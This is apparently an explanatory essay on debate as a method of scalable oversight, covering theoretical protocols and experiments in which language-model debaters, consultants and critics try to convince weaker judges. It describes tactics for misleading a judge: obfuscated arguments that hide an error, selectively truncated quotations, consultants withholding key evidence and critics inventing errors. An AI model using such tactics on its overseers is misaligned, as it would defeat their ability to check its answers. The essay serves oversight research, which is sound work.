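If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must inspect at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can read fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. If $\ell$ is too small, she never reads some part of the question in any debate, even though that part can change the answer. Letting the judge choose at random, and accepting an error rate of up to one third, lowers this minimum by at most 3 bits. For every problem that debate can decide in the PSPACE analogy, the number of bits needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

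These results are encouraging because the judge has to read so little, but they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which operation to name. With an obfuscated argument, the judge might still need to read only 20 bits, but nobody could tell her which ones. Reading a logical value is also much easier than deciding what somebody meant by "the iceberg". Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could read so little in debates between real language models.

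Another limit of doubly-efficient debate is that somebody must write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this form can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the version another model could judge is short. A physicist may recognize in seconds that an explanation is wrong, but need a whole textbook to prove it to a beginner. When the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters can explore only part of it, and a liar can hide an error in the rest.

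### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol for arguments that nobody can search completely. Alice is the prover, who defends an answer. Bob is the estimator, and he doesn't have to find her error. He only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

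1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination according to those probabilities and works out whether it makes the main claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
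5. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has got wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. When they reach a subclaim that is simple enough, a human judge decides it, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise with each round, so the human judgement at the end matters most.

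Suppose Alice is defending the false ledger. Bob says that her total is wrong and that exactly one of the 100 entries is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These estimates agree with one another, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. Each entry now has a 99% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the entry is true and loses 0.99 when it is the false one. On average, she gets

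$$0.99\times0.01-0.01\times0.99=0.$$

Alice can gain an advantage only by knowing more than Bob about where the error is. Bob still can't find the error, but that no longer makes him lose the debate.

The theorem guarantees that an honest estimator with only somewhat more computing power than a lying prover can keep her from gaining much, averaged over many questions. However, the bound on Bob's work grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is already about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theorem is useful only for small splits, and Alice would have to divide a real ledger over several rounds. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Constructing him as the proof does requires the correct answers at every step, which nobody would have in practice, so developers would have to hope that training produces one.

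### Arguments that depend on every step

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all 100 of her entries are true, he can say that one is false and give each a 1% chance of being false. He is then completely wrong about the total but only slightly wrong about each entry. To prevent this, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion.

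In symbols, let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let $f(z)$ be the conclusion that follows from them. Let $z'$ be a random list in which each answer differs from the correct one with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every such $z'$,

$$\Pr[f(z')\neq f(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, if Bob's error about each subclaim is at most 1%, his error about the conclusion is at most $\rho$ percent. A smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. For the true ledger, $\rho=100$, because an error of 1% on each entry can make Bob completely wrong about the total.

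By contrast, suppose two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and Alice truthfully says that most do. To deny this, Bob has to reject at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. However evenly he spreads his doubts, he must be wrong by 25 percentage points about at least one favourable study. This argument has $\rho=4$.

Consider a debate with one split in which the rules set $\rho=4$. Alice's reward is multiplied by $1/16$ in step 1, by $1/4$ in step 4 and by 1 when the human judge decides. If she is honest and challenges Bob as well as possible, her average total is:

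| Alice's true argument | Bob is honest | Bob says her claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies support the drug | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| All 100 entries must be correct | 0.0625 | 0.01 |

Lying about the drug leaves Bob 0.1875 worse off, but lying about the ledger leaves him 0.0525 better off. Alice also gets only 0.01 for the true ledger and 0 for the false one, so the protocol can't properly reward her for a true argument that depends on every step. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, whether or not they are stable.

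Many important arguments are unstable. A long mathematical proof fails if one lemma is false, and a misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions. A claim that a program has no security holes is true only if every part of the code is safe. Evidence from many sources can also be unstable if the result is close. If 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, retracting one of those 50 removes the majority, and $\rho=50$.

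Short chains are less of a problem. If a case for preschool subsidies has four links that must all hold, $\rho$ is only 4, the same as in the drug example. But if each link depends on its own chain of four links, the sensitivities multiply, and the whole argument has a $\rho$ of 16.

Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, so she can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different argument. A programmer could offer many overlapping tests, so her case holds even if a few of them prove little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest treating mathematics separately. They would require proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use their protocol for less exact claims.

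Even defining stability correctly was difficult. An earlier version of the paper defined it in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors on the July 2026 version.

### Whether other rules could do better

Li and colleagues show that the need for stability comes from more than the way Alice and Bob earn their rewards. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument.

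Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the studies support a drug, when most do not. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable must then be unfavourable, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking an unfavourable one at random. If the debate continues through three such levels, he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching her. Repeating the debate about 190 times would raise that chance to 95%. With 99 studies at each level, an exhaustive check would cover about 970,000 items.

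This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee applies to each question rather than to an average over many questions, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on exactly how Alice lied.

Li and colleagues also prove that if the best available argument has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, any protocol that uses people only as a source of answers needs roughly $\rho^d$ answers to find a false subclaim reliably. For the ledger, that means about 100 answers, which is no better than checking entries at random. A protocol could do better only by using further knowledge about human judgement, such as how people's answers to different questions are related.

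Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a second debater is needed. They object that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. Their alternative uses a single prover and works when the conclusion would hold even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers were wrong. The judge can then check a random sample, because a false conclusion would require more than that fraction of the answers to be wrong. One version needs a number of human answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, assuming the prover can't break the cryptography that commits it to its answers. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all.

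The single prover therefore succeeds with much the same robust argument that debate requires. Its disadvantage, Li and colleagues point out, is that somebody must specify the whole computation in advance, whereas debaters can decide how to divide a claim as they go. For a legal contract, the specification might be a list of checks to apply to every clause. A specification for the iceberg question would be much harder to write, because the debaters disagreed about what their words meant.

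## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The physics debates at OpenAI failed because of long arguments that neither the judge nor the honest debater could check. A dispute about what happens in a short story is easier to settle, because one sentence of the story may decide it. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested debate on such disputes using the same set of questions, QuALITY.

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories. To find the hard questions, they gave five people 45 seconds each to skim or search the text, while other people read all of it without a time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the skimmers got it wrong and the careful readers got it right. About half of the questions were hard by this definition. When new readers worked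 through a sample of the texts, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions.

Researchers usually assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong answer that careful readers found most tempting. The later experiments were hidden-information debates, in which the judge can't read the story. The stories are fictional and little known, so general knowledge hardly helps the judge.

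The questions also have agreed answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that many real questions are much less clear-cut.

### Why Mara leaves the colony

An invented example shows what an opponent can contribute. In a 6,000-word story, an engineer called Mara leaves a Mars colony at night, and the question is why. The right answer is that she is fetching medicine for her brother, and the wrong one is that she has fallen out with the other settlers.

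The debater with the wrong answer quotes two things Mara says at the gate: "I'm sick of every one of you" and "I'll never come back." A program confirms that both quotations occur in the story. The case looks strong to a judge who has read nothing else of the story.

His opponent then quotes the whole second sentence, "I'll never come back without the serum." She also quotes Mara later telling her brother, "If they'd known where I was going, they'd have locked the gate." Mara had staged the quarrel to get out. The first debater can still say that Mara was also angry, but he now has to explain the serum, and he has no line from the story to quote.

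In a consultancy, the judge would have to find the missing words herself. She could ask whether Mara had any other reason to leave, and the consultant could reply with another genuine quotation about a slammed door. She couldn't tell whether the story contained a better explanation that the consultant was hiding.

A debate can fail too. If the honest debater overlooks the serum and quotes only a line about the brother's cough, the judge may reasonably choose the wrong answer.

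### Written arguments that didn't help

The first experiments gave judges some access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three excerpts from the story. A writer earned 10 cents each time a judge accepted their argument for a right answer and 50 cents each time a judge accepted one for a wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Neither side replied to the other. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story and any other material they were given.

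On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments added. The excerpts helped, but there was no sign that the arguments did. In a later survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

The arguments may have failed because nobody answered them. To test this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to attack the existing arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due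 to chance. The arguments again made no significant difference when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain when unsure.

These results are evidence against using short written exchanges to help someone who can consult the source. They are weaker evidence about a judge who has to rely on the debaters, because a judge with five minutes and excerpts showing where to look could do much of the checking herself. The writers also knew the exchange would end after one reply, so a misleading counter-argument would go unanswered.

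### Student debaters and a lone consultant

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues changed both conditions. Their judges never saw the story, and each debate continued until the judge ended it. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations. The judge could ask questions and stated how likely she thought each answer was to be correct.

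Her score was

$$\log_2 p-0.05t,$$

where $p$ is the probability she finally gave the right answer and $t$ is the number of times she had asked for another round. Saying 50% at the start and stopping scores $-1$.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, a baseline they introduced in this study. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the most material a judge could receive in a round was the same in both formats. They also ran both formats with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in place of the human debaters.

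| Who argued | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, the 10-point advantage was barely statistically significant ($p=0.04$, from 154 debates and 96 consultancies). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Judges scored an average of $-0.89$ in debates and $-1.24$ in consultancies, so on average they would have scored better by answering 50% immediately than by questioning a human consultant.

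GPT-4's debates brought no such advantage, partly because it was a poor liar. When it was a consultant for the wrong answer, judges rejected that answer 87% of the time, but when it was a consultant for the right answer, they accepted it only 74% of the time. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. This is the pattern to hope for if debate is to keep working as models improve, but neither change was statistically significant.

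Michael and colleagues then read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge had been wrong, about 25 of each. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. In a third, she had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could answer what had just convinced her. In 52% of the failed consultancies, she had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

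The researchers expected more skilled debaters to omit less evidence and more skilled consultants to hide more. But skill would also help the dishonest debater, who might find strategies that these students missed. It is encouraging that obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in these debates, but the honest debater could usually point to a passage in the story. Debaters had nothing equivalent to point to in the dispute about water squirting from pipes.

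### Language models as debaters

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) put more work into the debaters and found the advantage that GPT-4 had failed to produce. The best debater used GPT-4-Turbo, a later OpenAI model. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater had up to 150 words per round, and a consultant had 300.

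| What the judge received | Accuracy, model judge | Accuracy, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, and it scored 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore recovered a little over 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the text. The human judges were 21 people who passed a test phase. Their 60% accuracy without a transcript was measured on a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate, but a slightly easier set of questions could not explain a gain that large.

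Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates without judge questions, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and counting only those verdicts raised accuracy to 94%. Pooling several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges direct the debate to what they are unsure about.

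In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming later repeated the experiment on a small budget with models that had not been optimized for persuasiveness, and still found that debate could help.

The system depended heavily on verified quotations. A program searched the story for the exact words of each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified if it found them. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. An invented quotation would fail this check, but Mara's shortened sentence would pass because "I'll never come back" does occur in the story. The opponent would have to supply the missing context.

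The model judge's accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed quotations from the debates, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy rose above that of an ordinary debate when the judge saw only quotations, so the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. This fits the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that excerpts helped judges and arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find debates easier to read with them.

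Poor quotations were also the main reason for human judges' mistakes. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer chose its evidence badly, sometimes repeating an old quotation when the story contained a decisive new one. In another 26%, the right answer was hard to show with quotations.

### When more persuasive debaters help

Khan and colleagues then tested whether judges would become less accurate as debaters became more persuasive. They made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each could choose from and whether it revised its arguments after criticism. Each debater argued both sides of each question in a tournament, so a high win rate meant it was persuasive whether or not it had the right answer.

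The researchers converted the results into ratings like those of chess players. Let $E_C$ be a debater's rating when it defends the correct answer and $E_I$ its rating when it defends the incorrect one. If it debates a copy of itself, the ratings imply that

$$\text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_C-E_I)/400}}.$$

If a debater's rating is the same whether it argues for the right answer or the wrong one, the judge is right half the time. If the rating is 200 points higher when it has the right answer, accuracy is 76%. Adding 100 points to both ratings doesn't change accuracy, so greater persuasiveness helps the judge only if it raises the rating for the right answer more than the rating for the wrong one.

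In these debates, debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger gap between $E_C$ and $E_I$, and judges were more accurate when these debaters argued against copies of themselves. The trend held for three model judges. Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters, built from Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with any of the GPT-4 debaters.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. Choosing from more drafts made consultants relatively better at defending wrong answers, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

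The quotations probably explain why debate was different. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and the best model invented fewer. A story usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a debater that searches it well gains more when it is arguing for the right answer. The conversations in which models out-persuaded champion debaters had no opponent and no program to check quotations, and listeners couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the QuALITY experiments, "persuasive" has the narrower meaning of being good at winning over a judge told to trust only verified evidence.

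The models' training may also explain part of the result. Developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, and the models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tempting wrong answers, but they acknowledge that debate might work less well with models disposed to deceive. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also a milder form of optimization than training a model to win.

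### Forced lies and hidden text

Critics have questioned both the baseline and the task. In consultancy, half of the consultants must defend the wrong answer, whereas an ordinary assistant chooses its own. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts all its answers will also be right 90% of the time, above the 88% people achieved with debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore consider consultancy a weak baseline.

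Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes letting the consultant choose which answer to defend and rewarding it for convincing the judge. If true answers are easier to argue for, this reward alone should train the model to choose them.

A researcher behind the original baseline replied that it was meant to measure how much a judge learns from the exchange. A judge who defers to an accurate model gets a high score without checking anything. Making the consultant argue each side equally often prevents this. The fair comparison for open consultancy would be a debate in which the debaters also choose their answers.

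Khan added that he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who read only one might accept it, but in a debate she would have to compare the two. When Kenton and colleagues later let consultants choose which answer to defend, their model judges were as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one.

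The reply justifies using consultancy as a measure, but the size of debate's lead still isn't meaningful on its own. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Together with its accuracy of 54%, this implies that it accepted about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Much of debate's 22-point lead with that judge therefore reflects how readily it accepted wrong answers in consultancies. The 10-point lead with human judges is a better guide to debate's advantage.

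Debate's lead over consultancy shrinks further against a fairer baseline. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed a judge one consultant's case for each answer, with neither consultant able to see the other's case. This "double consultancy" closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. In that experiment, which used a small model trained to debate, most of debate's benefit came from showing the judge both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other added much less.

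A more basic doubt is that almost anything that gives a judge pieces of a text she can't see is likely to help her. Kenton and colleagues describe such a judge as "artificially" limited. Debate has not done as well as simply giving her the text, and Khan and colleagues had found no general benefit from debate in earlier tests where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Michael and colleagues defend the design as a model of supervising a system that knows far more than its supervisor, who couldn't read all the relevant sources in a reasonable time. Their data also rule out the simplest version of the objection, because judges were more accurate after debates even though debaters revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story and human consultants revealed 5.8%. Who chose the text mattered more than how much of it the judge saw, since a consultant defending the wrong answer about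 Mara would never volunteer the sentence about the serum.

This makes a good case for using debate to select evidence from a source too long for the judge to read. Competing debaters in the 2018 experiment similarly selected better pixels than random selection did. It doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. Later tests, including several by Kenton and colleagues, used no hidden text.

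## Debates about problems the judge can see

A judge who can read a whole problem may still be unable to solve it. A debate gives her no new material, so it can help only by making the problem easier to judge, for instance by pointing her to the one step she needs to check.

### Small gains over answering alone

Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of questions, each with two possible answers. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five sets had no article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. In the ninth, the debaters and the judge could all see the same image. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

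Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of question, but it did not consistently improve on the judge answering alone. On the five text sets with no article, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, were both less accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 improved ($p=0.037$), and for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference could have been due to chance. A modest improvement for one judge out of four is weak evidence that debate helps. More persuasive debaters also made no clear difference to accuracy on these questions, although they had made judges more accurate about stories the judges could not see.

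Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly to blame, because developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge arguments. More training in judging might therefore help.

In other debates, one debater defended the answer it believed and the other had to oppose it. On the text questions with no article, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges noticed its wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also accepted its right choices less often. At that success rate, a judge who loses 5 percentage points of accuracy on right answers has to gain 26 on wrong ones to keep the same overall accuracy. The strongest judge was about as accurate overall in debate as in consultancy, and the weaker ones were less accurate.

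### A critic who may agree

Forcing a debater to attack a correct answer produces bad objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic (a copy of the same model) reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. Both then make speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so neither format requires a model to lie.

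The problems were 976 programming tasks, in which a correct program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule connecting the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid without error. Some judges were far weaker than the debaters. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

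Accuracy can be misleading here because most of the proposed solutions were right. If 74 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but catches no errors. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Let $a$ be the number of right solutions accepted, $b$ wrong ones accepted, $c$ right ones rejected and $d$ wrong ones rejected. Then

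$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac12\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}+\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right).$$

The judge who accepts every solution scores 0.43. A judge who accepts 70 of the 74 right solutions and rejects 17 of the 26 wrong ones scores 0.82, with an accuracy of 87%.

The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The judges' scores come from a June 2026 update of *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. The critics' scores are calculated from the error counts in the paper. "Solution only" means the judge saw the proposed solution without any speeches.

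| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.5 |

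Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. Judging by the error counts, the Gemini judge accepted about 49% of wrong solutions after a consultancy and 22% after a debate, while the Opus judge accepted 70% and 47%.

Julian Michael objected, in a comment on the update, that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because debate makes judges less inclined to say yes. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted solutions as often as the real judges did. For the first pairing, the random judges' scores would differ by only about one point between the two formats, so the effect Michael described can't explain the 14-point gap. Plain accuracy also rose, though by less: 7.6 percentage points for the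 Qwen judge, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

The instructions to the judge are a bigger problem. They told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through a test of its own. With a shorter prompt that omitted this advice, the first Qwen judge did much better after consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the larger Qwen model as judge, the lead was 3.3 points with the original prompt and an insignificant 1.9 with the shorter one. In all four versions the judge scored between 83 and 85 after a debate, so the lead shrank only because scores after consultancy rose. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the sounder estimate for this pairing. They didn't repeat the puzzles with the shorter prompt, so debate's gains on them may be inflated too.

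A second consultant did not help the judges as much as the critic did. When another copy of the debater solved the programming tasks independently and defended its own solution, the first Qwen judge improved by about 2 points, which could be chance, and the weaker Qwen judge got 5.6 points worse. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, adding a second consultant closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, but that consultant always defended the opposite answer, whereas two consultants who choose their own answers can make the same mistake.

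### A program with a wrong lower limit

One of the programming tasks shows how a critic can help a judge that can already see everything. The program receives two numbers, $n$ and $s$. It must build a tree of $n$ connected points, starting from a single root, so that the sizes of the points add up to $s$, or report that no such tree exists. A point's size is one plus the number of points below it.

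The proposer's program reported that no tree existed only when $s$ was smaller than $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. This comes from putting all the other points directly below the root, so that the root has size $n$ and the other $n-1$ points have size 1. With three points, the minimum is 5, so totals of 3 and 4 are impossible, but the program tries to build trees for them.

Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples in the problem statement and an easy case with two points. It found nothing wrong and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic said that the true minimum was $2n-1$. The judge then tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, an input that neither debater had tested, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5. It rejected the program, which had failed six of its ten hidden tests.

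Noticing that the limit was wrong required some insight, but checking the critic's claim required only adding three numbers. The 2018 proposal relied on flaws being easier to check than to find.

The gpt-oss judge failed in a similar situation. A program printed 4 when its input was 0, although the correct output was 1. The critic identified the input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge could have found both errors by tracing three lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

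### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when both the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

In the three successful pairings, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge did when given only the solution (see table). In the other two, the critic was level with the judge or worse. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at finding them, so this simpler explanation can't account for why only three pairings succeeded.

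The evidence about checking comes from Claude Opus, which reviewed transcripts for signs that the judge had worked something out for itself. Among correct verdicts in full debates, it found such signs in 91% to 100% for the three successful pairings. For gpt-oss, the share fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates, and for the weakest Qwen judge it fell from 67% to 53%. When these judges had a critic's opinion, they apparently summarized it. No person checked the reviewer's labels, but modest labelling errors wouldn't explain a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss.

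Judges need to check critics' claims because critics sometimes invent errors. In the programming debates, critics objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of all cases. One critic skipped a line that updated a counter when tracing a correct program, and reported an output of −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace.

Even the successful judges may have checked less carefully than the review suggests. After debates, their scores were within about 3 points of the critic's, which would be expected if they mostly copied its verdict. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues report that the first Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The researchers now think the judges were probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it much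 of the time. Other factors may also contribute to the gap in recall, since cases that defeat a good critic are probably harder for everyone, and the judge and critic belong to the same model family and may share blind spots.

The requirement for a better critic therefore has stronger support than the requirement for a judge who checks. The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in the other two, so the five pairings can't show what would happen if only one held.

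Michael made a related objection, that a critic free to agree is more like an extra grader than an opponent. If the judge only copies a good critic, developers could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict. But they would then have to trust the critic, and debate is meant for situations where nobody can. The experiment shows that a mostly honest critic can improve a weak judge's verdicts, but not whether the judge could resist a critic trying to mislead it.

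### Why the rebuttals made no difference

In another test, Elasky and colleagues gave judges only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. For the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict as in full debates 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

In the tree problem, rebuttals are unlikely to help. Once the critic has given the minimum total, the judge can find an input that breaks the program, and nothing the proposer says will change the program's output. If the critic has missed the error, a second speech from the same model is unlikely to find it. The opening already contains the critic's reasoning as well as its verdict. With the Gemini models, leaving out the rebuttals cut the cost of judging an existing solution from about $0.49 per puzzle to $0.13.

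This applies to critics that say what they believe. A critic rewarded for winning might open with a false but plausible objection, and the proposer would then need a chance to answer. That answer may not help much. In the counter example, the critic responded by repeating its error, though a judge who checked the disputed line could have seen who was right.

### Mathematics, and answers that may be wrong

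The June update added three sets of competition mathematics problems, pooled in this table:

| Debaters / judge | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate without rebuttals | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

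Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes because full debate significantly beat consultancy. But all three judges did worse after hearing a consultant than when they saw only the solution, apparently because the consultant's explanation persuaded them to accept wrong answers. With a full debate, the first judge did about 5 points better than with the solution alone, the second did almost the same, and the third did 5 points worse. Much of debate's lead over consultancy in mathematics therefore arises because consultants made the judges less accurate. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, debate beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

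Mathematics is also hard to score, which is why the original paper left it out. Hidden tests check what a program does, but a final number can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted the crucial step of a proof without checking it, and the benchmark would count this as a success for the critic because the number happened to be correct.

When a debate's outcome disagrees with the official answer, the official answer is sometimes wrong. The researchers had earlier used BigCodeBench, a popular collection of 1,140 programming tasks. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this largely to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series covering every day from a start date to an end date, including both, but a program could pass the test only if its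 series was one day shorter. The judge approved both debaters' sensible programs, but they failed the test. An automated review found possible flaws in 57% of the tasks.

### As the judge falls further behind

A stronger judge needs the critic less, but a judge that is too weak can't use what the critic says. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisor, deteriorates as the gap in capability widens. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model rated 400 points above another on such a scale wins about ten votes in eleven.

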